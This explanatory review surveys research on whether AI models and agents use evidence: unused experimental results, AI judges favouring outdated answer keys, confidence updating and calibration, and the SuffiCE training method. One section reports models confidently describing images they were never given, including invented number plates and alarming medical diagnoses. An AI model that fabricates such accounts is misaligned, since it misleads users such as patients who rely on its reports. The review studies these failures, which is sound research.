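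In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. Contrary evidence led an agent to revise a belief in only 26% of them. These figures are hard to translate into a rate of wrong answers, because some results need no response and an agent may use a result without mentioning it. Unused evidence was also most common in routine work such as running simulations (82%), where the agents performed best, and least common in tasks such as identifying an unknown substance (60%).

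The study also suggests that the scaffold, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools, has little influence on success. It accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. On the tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they were given nearly all of a successful earlier run, not just its first steps.

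### Evidence that agents find but cannot interpret

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) invented organisms so that AI agents could not rely on prior knowledge. Each of the 60 simulated organisms has 20 genes with made-up names, a hidden network connecting them, and three measurable traits. A single fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, makes the organism ill. An agent can run up to 31 experiments, changing gene activity and observing the traits. It must then name the fault before trying a treatment.

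The seven models were better at treating the illness than at diagnosing it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus scored only 55% on diagnosis and Sonnet 35%. A model can cure an organism without the right diagnosis, because changing a different gene can compensate for the fault.

The researchers could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which experiments would distinguish the true cause from the alternatives. In 43 organisms, at least one alternative fitted the first symptoms but an available experiment could rule it out. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions on these organisms, but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. They typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing the evidence, so they had time to use it. In one session, three experiments on a gene called G008 all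 favoured the true cause over G008, but 14 experiments later the agent still blamed G008.

To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues took one record of experiments for each of the 43 organisms and asked all seven models to choose between the true cause and a rival.

| What the model received | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The record and the result that each cause predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
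| The record alone | 51–74% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it if they were told what each cause predicted. They struggled to work out those predictions, which are the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem, on their own.

This makes the 91% figure less damning than it sounds. Someone who knew the hidden network could use the evidence to tell the causes apart, but the agents had to infer the network from a few dozen experiments. The study does not establish how well an ideal reasoner would do with the same records.

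The models also read too much into uninformative results. When both causes predicted nearly the same result, the models recognised only 30–53% of the time that they could not tell the causes apart from that result. Usually they chose the cause whose prediction was slightly closer, even though an "undetermined" option was available.

### Judges that reward the old answer

A good scoring method should penalise agents for keeping an answer that the data no longer support. Zhang and Li tested the benchmark's own score and two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges read the question, the original answer key and a shortened record of the agent's work, but were not told that the data might have changed.

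The table gives each scorer's AUROC, which here is the chance that the scorer ranks a run that followed the reversed data above one that did not. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Scorer | Chance of ranking the run that followed the data higher |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, told to check the evidence | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to check the evidence | 0.73 |

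With ordinary instructions, both judges did far worse than a coin toss because they treated the outdated key as correct even when the agent's own analysis contradicted it. The revised instructions required a low score for any answer that the agent's analysis did not support, even if it matched the key. In one run, Opus found that the gene HES1 was barely active in the relevant cells but chose it anyway "by ruling those out, not because the data show it". The Opus judge gave this run 6 out of 10 under the ordinary instructions and 3 under the revised ones.

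Better instructions reduced the problem, but the judges still gave some credit to answers whose evidence was missing. The researchers did not compare the judges with human graders.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

AI models often answer questions about images they were not given. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models without any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt told them to rely on the visual evidence, the rate was 90–100% for most models.

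The models described the missing images in specific detail. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, with a note saying that one image was attached when none was. Its answers tended towards disease and included heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

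These models failed to notice that evidence was missing, which is different from ignoring an image that is there. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without images, which seems closer to ignoring images, but guessing inflates this ratio. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

On a set of medical questions with five options, where random guessing would get 20%, GPT-5.1 got 44% without images and 66% with them. The text raised its score about 24 points above chance, and the images added another 22.

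### Is the fault in the models or the benchmarks?

Changing the benchmark makes a large difference to how often models appear to ignore evidence. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Some reworked the original question, and the hardest were written from the image alone. Because the image stays the same, differences in accuracy between the versions must come from the questions.

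They then tested six small open models without the images. Accuracy fell to 1–9% on every version. Even on the original benchmark questions, it fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, so the models kept only 10–15% of their accuracy, compared with the 70–80% that Asadi and colleagues found.

The answer format probably explains much of this gap. Singla and colleagues had models write their own answers, which a judge compared with the correct ones, so there were no options to eliminate and little chance of a lucky guess. The models they tested also have only 4 to 11 billion parameters, and larger models have learned more facts that could help them answer without an image. The team did not test the leading commercial models without images because of the cost, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference matters.

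Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three existing benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image. Only 23–26% of the questions remained. The share removed overstates how many questions were faulty, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions.

On a benchmark of college-level subjects, the three models answered 67–73% of the surviving questions correctly once they had the images, so they must have used the images. On a benchmark of microscope images, they scored only 15–23%, about what random guessing among five options would achieve. The surviving microscope questions may simply be harder, or the models may make good use of charts and diagrams but little use of microscope images.

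A model can also do poorly without an image and still pay too little attention to what the image shows. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open models could tell if a given object was in a picture. The models were right 94–98% of the time with the picture and 50–57% without it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop suggests that they check the picture for the object, but doesn't prove it.

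The researchers then used an image editor to replace the object with an unrelated one. The six models they tested on these pictures still said the original object was there in 27–63% of cases. The models seem to have relied partly on the surroundings, as someone might assume a baseball player has a glove. Some edits may have been imperfect, which would raise these figures. The researchers also offered an "unknown" option in tests with missing or damaged pictures. With no picture at all, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. For these models, unlike the Claude agents, the lack of a way to abstain was not the main problem.

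*Mirage Probes* suggests that when models answer without visual evidence, they may rely on the wording of the question or on a false image they form internally. Simple classifiers that read the internal activity of two open models could tell whether a response matched the answer the model gave without the image. They were right 57–75% of the time on single responses, where guessing would give 50%, and 71–97% when they compared matched pairs. If the paper is right, rewriting benchmark questions would remove only the reliance on wording. But the experiment shows a correlation, and nobody has yet altered the internal activity to see whether the answers change.

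Training may help with either cause. Singla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers to their image-based questions. Its accuracy on 200 questions from other sources rose from 41% to between 49% and 58%, depending on the type of question used in training. They interpret this as a sign that the model relied less on text, although better reasoning about the same visual information could also have raised the score.

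## When the evidence changes, does confidence move by the right amount?

In most tests, a model's confidence moves in the right direction when the evidence changes, but usually not by the right amount. The size of the change also depends on things that should not matter, such as whether the evidence contradicts the model's earlier answer, or whether it comes as a list or a summary. Insensitivity to input and miscalibrated confidence overlap here, because a model that gives evidence too little or too much weight also reports the wrong probabilities.

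### Grether's equation

Economists often describe partial use of evidence with an equation from Grether (1980). As *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) explains, it lets the prior odds and the likelihood ratio have different weights:

log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

Bayes' theorem sets both weights, a and b, to 1. A person or model underreacts to the evidence if a is below 1 and overreacts if a is above 1. If b is below 1, the person or model gives too little weight to what it knew beforehand.

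In the medical test example, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 3 instead of 9, because halving the logarithm of 9 gives the logarithm of 3. The odds rise from 1/4 to 3/4, a probability of 43%. After a negative result, they fall from 1/4 to 1/12, or 8%. The correct probabilities are 69% and 3%, so both estimates move in the right direction but not far enough. Model A, which ignores the test, has a = 0. Model C overreacts, with an a of about 2 after a positive result and 1.5 after a negative one.

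Giving the test half its proper weight looks like ordinary miscalibration in a log of reports and outcomes, and recalibration corrects it. Replacing each report of 43% with 69% and each report of 8% with 3% makes the model's reports the same as Model B's.

The repair fails if the model weakens two sources of evidence by different amounts. Suppose the hospital adds a second, weaker test, which is positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of well ones, whatever the first test shows. Its likelihood ratio is 3 for a positive result and 1/3 for a negative one. If the model gives the strong test half its proper weight and the weak test its full weight, both tests shift its odds by a factor of 3. When the tests disagree, the shifts cancel out and the model reports 20%.

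| Strong test | Weak test | Patients | Ill | True probability | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 105 | 45 | 43% | 20% |
| Negative | Positive | 195 | 15 | 8% | 20% |

Of these 300 patients, 60 are ill, so the 20% estimate is perfectly calibrated. Recalibration therefore can't separate the two groups, just as it can't repair Model A.

The same problem arises when patients have different priors, if a and b differ. If a and b are equal, the reported log odds are a fixed multiple of the correct ones, so temperature scaling corrects them exactly.

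### Estimates for people and models

Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that people adjust their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires, which psychologists call conservatism. But Kahneman and Tversky (1973) found that people sometimes neglect the base rate in favour of details about the individual case. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overreacted to informative clues while their earlier beliefs faded towards 50%. The weight people give to earlier beliefs and to new evidence varies from task to task.

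Language models often give too little weight to the prior. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models how common one of two answers was before they judged a text. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, shifted their log odds in the right direction but by only 6–51% of the ideal amount. This estimate is rough because the models put only about half their probability on the two permitted answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of a model's initial preference between answers survived when the prompt supplied evidence. The weight on that preference ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across nine models. It also depended on the source of the evidence. Gemma-4-E4B kept 60% of its preference when a user stated the evidence, but none when the evidence came from a software tool.

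The most direct test of whether updates are the right size comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The models then read up to 16 results from related experiments and, after each one, stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly.

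The study compared each change in a model's odds with the change in how often the hypotheses were true. If the model's odds rise ninefold where the true odds rise only threefold, the model has overreacted. Models generally overreacted to each result. They also started with probabilities that were too low, and their average probability was below 50% even though half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

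The models also weighted sources unequally, as in the example with two tests. All of them gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work by the same mechanism, and most gave too much to broad summaries of gene activity that had little to do with the hypothesis. This fits what happened when Igoe and colleagues tried to correct the models' probabilities. Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error but did not change the ranking. Training an open model with proper scoring rules improved both calibration and ranking, and the best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82.

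### A model's own answer and someone else's advice

Seeing its earlier answer again gives a model no new evidence about the question, so its confidence should stay the same. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers measured its confidence from its token probabilities. A second prompt then gave made-up advice, attributed to a fictional model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and either displayed the first model's answer or replaced it with "xx". Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer.

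Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see that answer and 33% when it could not. When the adviser gave no opinion, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden but 21 points too high with it visible. When the researchers displayed a wrong answer to a trivial question about even numbers, the model gave a different answer 75% of the time, so it was not simply copying.

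When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' theorem requires, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. For example, if a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, which is a confidence of 63%. A drop 2.6 times as large would take it to 36%, and the model would switch answers. Advice from someone who is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the model's confidence. But when this adviser disagreed, the model usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77%.

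The two biases partly cancel when a model is shown its answer along with an objection to it. In that case, average confidence was 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. A tester who saw only the 9-point figure might conclude that the model handles criticism fairly well. GPT-4o also showed both biases.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six newer open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration without retraining. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that the confidence a model states in words reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, while its token probabilities follow the evidence. That can't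 fully explain the bias, because the 2025 experiment also found it in token probabilities.

### Adding, replacing and removing information

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-4o science questions and school maths problems with different kinds of evidence in the prompt. The table shows the change in its stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving it no evidence.

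| Evidence | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Maths: confidence | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | +6 | +19 | +7 | +73 |
| About half of the explanation | +2 | +9 | +4 | +53 |
| Conflicting statements | −5 | −6 | −4 | −8 |
| Explanation of another question | −6 | −3 | −3 | −5 |

Confidence always moved in the same direction as accuracy, and by roughly the right amount when the evidence was bad. The mismatch was large in maths because GPT-4o was already overconfident without an explanation. It stated 92% confidence and was right 24% of the time, so its confidence had almost no room to rise when it was given one.

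Kim and colleagues count the last row as a failure because irrelevant evidence should not change a belief. But the irrelevant text did make the model less accurate, so its lower confidence in its answers was appropriate. Bayes' theorem gives how much an ideal reasoner should believe a claim, while calibration here depends on how often an easily distracted model answers correctly.

The researchers also varied how reliable the evidence sounded while keeping the correct answer in it. Models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source rather than an anonymous post, and when it was detailed rather than vague. But they were more accurate with the anonymous and vague versions, so their confidence moved in the wrong direction.

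In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added notes to 500 medical exam questions, the strongest of which warned that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. GPT-5's confidence barely changed, going from 81% to 80%. If confidence should match the chance of being right, this was the appropriate response, because the notes left the medical facts unchanged and GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 82–84%. The researchers instead interpret it as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

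Their second experiment gives stronger evidence of a fault. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as the only right choice.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 19% | 81% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 38% | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 37% | 90% | 87% |
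| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 16% | 91% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 24% | 99% | 100% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 64 points but its confidence fell by 12, and the two small open models became more confident. Still, GPT-5 was confidently wrong much less often than the others. Only 19% of its responses were wrong with at least 80% confidence, compared with 83% for Llama.

The wording of the new option probably makes the models look worse than they are. Deleting an answer doesn't remove any information about the patient, so a model that can make the diagnosis has no reason to answer that the information is insufficient. An option such as "none of the above" would have been a fairer test. But when a model's preferred diagnosis was missing from the list, its confidence in whatever it chose instead should still have been low.

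### Changes of mind that someone could predict

All these tests require known answers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for faulty updates without needing them. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs that new evidence might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. So someone who expects new evidence to raise their confidence, on average, should already be more confident.

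Model B satisfies this. The test has a 26% chance of coming back positive, which moves the model's confidence to 69%, and a 74% chance of coming back negative, which moves it to 3%. Weighted by those chances, its confidence after the test averages 20%, the same as its starting point. The average is 25% for Model C and 17% for the model that gives the test half its proper weight.

He and colleagues collect a model's first and later beliefs on many questions and fit the line

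change in belief = M × first belief + constant

where M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian reasoner it should be zero apart from chance. With a score of 0.1, beliefs that start at 80% change by 6 points more, on average, than beliefs that start at 20%. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call entrenchment.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about which conference papers to accept. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step of a model's reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt had a positive score. The average score was 0.10 for contested opinions, 0.09 for papers and 0.04 for forecasts. Asking the models to think critically hardly helped. But when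 a model debated a copy of itself about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero.

Rational forecasts often drift steadily in one direction. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month, and a forecaster gives the chance that it will happen by a deadline 12 months away. The forecast starts at 21.5%, falls to 19.9% after one quiet month, and keeps falling until the event happens or the deadline passes. Each fall is 98% likely, but the forecast is still rational because the 2% chance of a jump to 100% balances the likely small drop. Similarly, a forecaster who is 80% sure might have a three-in-four chance of moving up to 85% and a one-in-four chance of dropping to 65%. Most changes then favour the existing belief even though the average change is zero.

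He and colleagues sometimes describe their principle as saying that the direction of a change in confidence should not be predictable. Both forecasters would wrongly fail that standard. The regression avoids this error because it uses the size of each change as well as its direction, so a few large reversals can offset many small steps. The score could still be misleading in a small sample that happens to contain too few reversals.

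A positive score also doesn't show whether the first belief or the later one was wrong. If a model starts at 60% on claims that are true 80% of the time, good reasoning will tend to raise its confidence, and the score will be positive even though the model is correcting itself. There is some evidence against this reading. On forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, but the researchers did not establish the same link for conference papers.

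A more basic limit is that a perfect score doesn't show that a model uses its evidence. Model A gets a perfect score of zero because it never changes its belief.

The experiment also gave the models no new outside evidence after they formed their first belief; they could only reason further. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the score to models that choose experiments and receive the results, and found no entrenchment. The first results seemed to replace most of the models' earlier beliefs. Together with the advice experiment, this suggests that models keep to their own conclusions when they reason alone but change them too easily when given outside information.

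### How much evidence a belief stands for

Two beliefs can have the same probability but rest on different amounts of evidence. One head in two tosses of a coin and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50% chance of heads. But for someone who began with no idea how biased the coin was, one more head raises the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%. Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence, or how extreme it is (such as the proportion of heads), from its weight, or how much of it there is (such as the number of tosses). They found that people's confidence depends more on strength than on weight.

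Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, worked out how to measure weight in language models. They give a model some evidence about a coin, add 16 new tosses, and ask for an estimate. By varying the proportion of heads in both, they find how much the final estimate depends on each. The weight of the old belief, in tosses, is

weight = 16 × (effect of the old proportion / effect of the new proportion)

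If the old evidence consists of 64 tosses and the new evidence of 16, an ideal reasoner's estimate depends four times as much on the old proportion as on the new one, which gives the old belief a weight of 64 tosses. If a model's estimate depends equally on both proportions, its old belief has a weight of only 16 tosses.

The researchers presented 64 coin tosses either as a full list or as a summary of the number of heads and tails. The list and the summary contain the same information about the coin, so each should be worth 64 tosses. For nine open models that answered without reasoning first, the list was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151. The table shows results for four of these models when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses.

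| Model | Weight of 64 tosses as a list | Weight of 64 tosses as a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 |

Larger models were no closer to 64. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, the largest model gave the summary as much weight as 25 tosses, instead of 9.

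The proposed explanation is that these models keep an estimate but no count of the evidence behind it. Each time a model answers, it works out the weight of the evidence again from the text in its context, so the result depends on how that text is laid out. A summary includes the number 64, but a model that answers immediately can use the proportion and overlook the amount of evidence.

An experiment with reasoning supports this. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave both the list and the summary a weight of 58 to 67 tosses. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Two of the three proprietary models tested, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, gave both forms a weight near 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55–73% of the weight of the list.

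Real evidence rarely comes with an exact count, as coin flips do. But AI systems often replace a long conversation with a summary to save space. Even if the summary preserves the model's current beliefs, those beliefs may then shift too easily or too slowly when new evidence arrives.

### Errors between questions and within them

Li, Shung and Stadie, who defined evidence sensitivity as a match between the change in confidence and the change in the true probability, also show how much of a model's error comes from failing to achieve it. They take each question with several different sets of evidence. For one question, the mean squared gap between confidence and the model's true chance of success is the sum of two parts:

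- the between-question error, which is (average confidence − average success)²
- the within-question error, which is half the average of (change in confidence − change in success)² over all ordered pairs of evidence sets, including each set paired with itself

In the proof, the error in each case is confidence minus success. The mean squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. The variance is half the average squared difference between the errors in two cases, and that difference is the change in confidence from one case to the other minus the change in success.

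Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time without a key document and 90% of the time with it. The table compares three ways the model could state its confidence.

| Confidence without document | Confidence with document | Between-question error | Within-question error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 80% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

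The confidence in the first row is perfectly calibrated over the two cases, because the model succeeds half the time on average. But it doesn't change with the document, and no other constant would reduce the within-question error of 0.16. The confidence in the last row is slightly too low in both cases, but it rises by exactly the right amount.

### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie built a training method called SuffiCE around this idea. They make several versions of each question with different evidence. For a medical case, every version includes the patient's history, and some add the physical examination, scans or other tests. A frozen copy of the model answers each version ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes the target confidence. A second copy reads the question and the evidence and chooses between "A", for answering now, and "S", for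 seeking more information. Its confidence is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "S". Training adjusts this confidence to match the target under the log score, which penalises confidence that is too high or too low.

They tested the method on four open models, using emergency admissions for abdominal illness, medical exam cases and questions that require facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B on the Wikipedia questions. The Brier score compares confidence with the success rate over ten answers. The last column is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success when a question gains evidence.

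| Source of confidence | Brier score | AUROC | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.182 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Number stated in words | 0.203 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Untrained model with Platt scaling | 0.123 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| SuffiCE | 0.092 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Platt scaling accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in the Brier score, so a large part of the original error was in the level of confidence. SuffiCE also improves the ranking of the cases, which Platt scaling leaves unchanged. Across all the models and datasets, SuffiCE's Brier score was 20–60% lower than the untrained model's and 5–28% lower than with Platt scaling.

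The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B only on questions with complete evidence, for the same number of steps. This version could learn which questions are hard, but not what missing evidence looks like. It did worse than SuffiCE on every measure. On the Wikipedia questions, its Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.078 for SuffiCE. Platt scaling alone scored 0.099 there, so training on complete evidence did no better than a simple correction.

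On the Wikipedia questions, the untrained model became more confident with every relevant paragraph, whether or not it had enough information to answer. One question asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The first paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, the second identifies the convert as Ali, and only the third names the arbitrator. When the untrained model saw only the first two paragraphs for questions of this kind, its confidence was 0.71, but it answered correctly only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence was 0.16. To test whether the trained model was just responding to the amount of text, the researchers compared versions with any two of the three paragraphs. SuffiCE's confidence rose only when the third paragraph was present.

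A medical case shows the same problem. A two-day-old boy has a swollen abdomen and has not passed any stool. An X-ray shows a blockage, but only a biopsy can confirm that the cause is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells.

| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
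| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

SuffiCE is still far too confident when given only the history, but a doctor could use the jump from 51% to 97% to decide when to stop ordering tests.

The trained confidence carries over only partly to new kinds of cases. After training on the emergency admissions, where the model usually succeeds, it was too confident on the medical exam cases. After training on the exam cases, it was too cautious on the admissions, and its Brier score of 0.167 was worse than the untrained model's 0.124. Both times, it still ranked cases better than the untrained model did. In biology, Igoe and colleagues found the reverse, with calibration carrying over to a new field but not the ability to rank hypotheses. Calibration probably carried over partly because half of the hypotheses were true in each field, so the right average confidence stayed the same. Ranking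 hypotheses in a new field also takes knowledge of that field, while noticing that a decisive test is missing may be a more general skill.

The skill may not depend on self-knowledge either. Li, Shung and Stadie trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict when a different model, Kimi K2.6, would answer correctly, without showing it Kimi's answers. Qwen's Brier scores were at least as good as those of a copy of Kimi trained to predict its own success.

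## Is a calibrated belief that ignores the evidence good enough?

A calibrated belief that ignores the evidence is sometimes good enough to act on, because evidence has practical value only if it could change what someone does. But such a belief is usually not justified. Many philosophers consider it irrational to disregard facts one already has, however often the resulting beliefs turn out to be true.

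### The value of free evidence

I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free evidence never lowers expected utility for an agent who will use it rationally. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Torsell traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

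The proof compares choosing an act now with seeing a result first and choosing afterwards. Let V(act, result) be the expected utility of an act given a particular result. Then:

value of choosing now = the highest, over all acts, of the average of V(act, result)

value of looking first = the average, over all results, of the highest V(act, result)

Both averages weight each result by its probability. An agent who looks at the evidence first can still take the act that seemed best beforehand, so looking is worth at least as much as choosing without looking. Looking is worth more if some possible result would make a different act better.

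For the theorem to apply, looking at the evidence must be free and must not itself make the agent worse off. This excludes someone who would enjoy a detective novel less after reading the last page. Looking also must not change the facts that determine how well each act turns out. This excludes a poker player who openly peeks at an opponent's cards, because the opponent will then play differently. Finally, the agent must update by Bayes' theorem and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restrictions.

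Within those limits, the theorem supports the requirement of total evidence, the principle that people should base their credences on everything they know. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz uses Good's proof to justify the principle and discusses its apparent conflict with demands for equal treatment, such as over whether an employer may use information about an applicant's sex.

### When does each fault cost more?

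Suppose the test for the 1,000 patients is free. Treating an ill patient is worth 10, treating a well one is worth −c, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. If the probability of illness is p, a doctor should treat when 10p is greater than c(1 − p), that is, when p is above c/(10 + c).

If c is 4, the threshold is 29%. Models B and C both give a probability above 29% after a positive test and below it after a negative test, so a doctor who follows either model treats the 260 patients who test positive. The total gain is 180 × 10 − 80 × 4 = 1,480, or 1.48 per patient. Model A always gives 20%, so a doctor who follows it treats no one and gains nothing. Model C's exaggeration is harmless here because 69% and 95% lead to the same decision.

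If c is 30, the threshold rises to 75%. Models A and B never report a figure that high, so their followers rightly treat no one. Model C's followers still treat everyone who tests positive and lose 80 × 30 − 180 × 10 = 600, or 0.60 per patient. The table also includes a treatment that does little harm to well patients.

| Cost of treating a well patient | Threshold | Gain per patient: A | B | C |
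|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.20 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 29% | 0 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 30 | 75% | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

In the last row, the test has no value even to Model B, because neither result should change the decision. Model C does worse with the test than without it. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because Model C does not update by Bayes' theorem. Its 95% confidence implies an average gain of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 per patient treated, but the actual result is an average loss of 2.31.

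Calibrated reports can't mislead a doctor in this way. Among all patients who get the same report, the average payoff the doctor calculates from it is the average payoff the doctor will actually get. Following Model A is therefore never worse than the better of two simple policies, treating everyone or treating no one, but it is also never better.

Which fault is worse therefore depends on the threshold for treatment. Model A leads to wrong decisions when the threshold is between 3% and 69%, because treatment should then depend on the test result. Model C leads to wrong decisions when the threshold is between 1% and 3% or between 69% and 95%.

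The Brier score in effect averages over all possible thresholds. This can be shown with many doctors whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A doctor with threshold t loses t for each needless treatment and 1 − t for each ill patient left untreated. If a well patient gets the report P, every doctor with a threshold below P treats needlessly, and the average loss is P²/2. If an ill patient gets the report P, every doctor with a threshold above P fails to treat, and the average loss is (1 − P)²/2. Both are half the Brier score. The average loss from ignoring the test is therefore five times the average loss from overstating it, the same ratio as the Brier scores gave. But a hospital that always uses a threshold of 75% is better off with Model A than with Model C.

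### Would the belief change if it were false?

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires a belief to be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not have held it had it been false. Unlike sensitivity to evidence, this condition also requires the evidence to depend on the fact.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) illustrates the sensitivity condition with two lottery tickets. One has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and its owner has heard nothing about the draw. The other had a better chance, but its owner has read in a newspaper that different numbers won. Allowing for misprints, the chance that it won is now also one in a million. Most people would say that the newspaper reader knows the ticket lost and that the other owner does not. The probabilities are equal,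 so they cannot explain the difference, but sensitivity can. If the newspaper reader's ticket had won, the paper would probably have printed its numbers. If the other ticket had won, its owner would still believe that it had lost.

Courts draw a similar distinction. Suppose a bus causes an accident, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. A civil court may find against the company. If the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, the court typically will not. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

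The problem is starker in the gatecrasher case, where 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium and only ten bought tickets. The chance that any particular spectator sneaked in is 99%, yet convicting one on that basis alone seems wrong. A court that relied on such statistics would convict all 1,000 spectators, including the ten who paid, and would still be well calibrated because it would be right about 99% of them.

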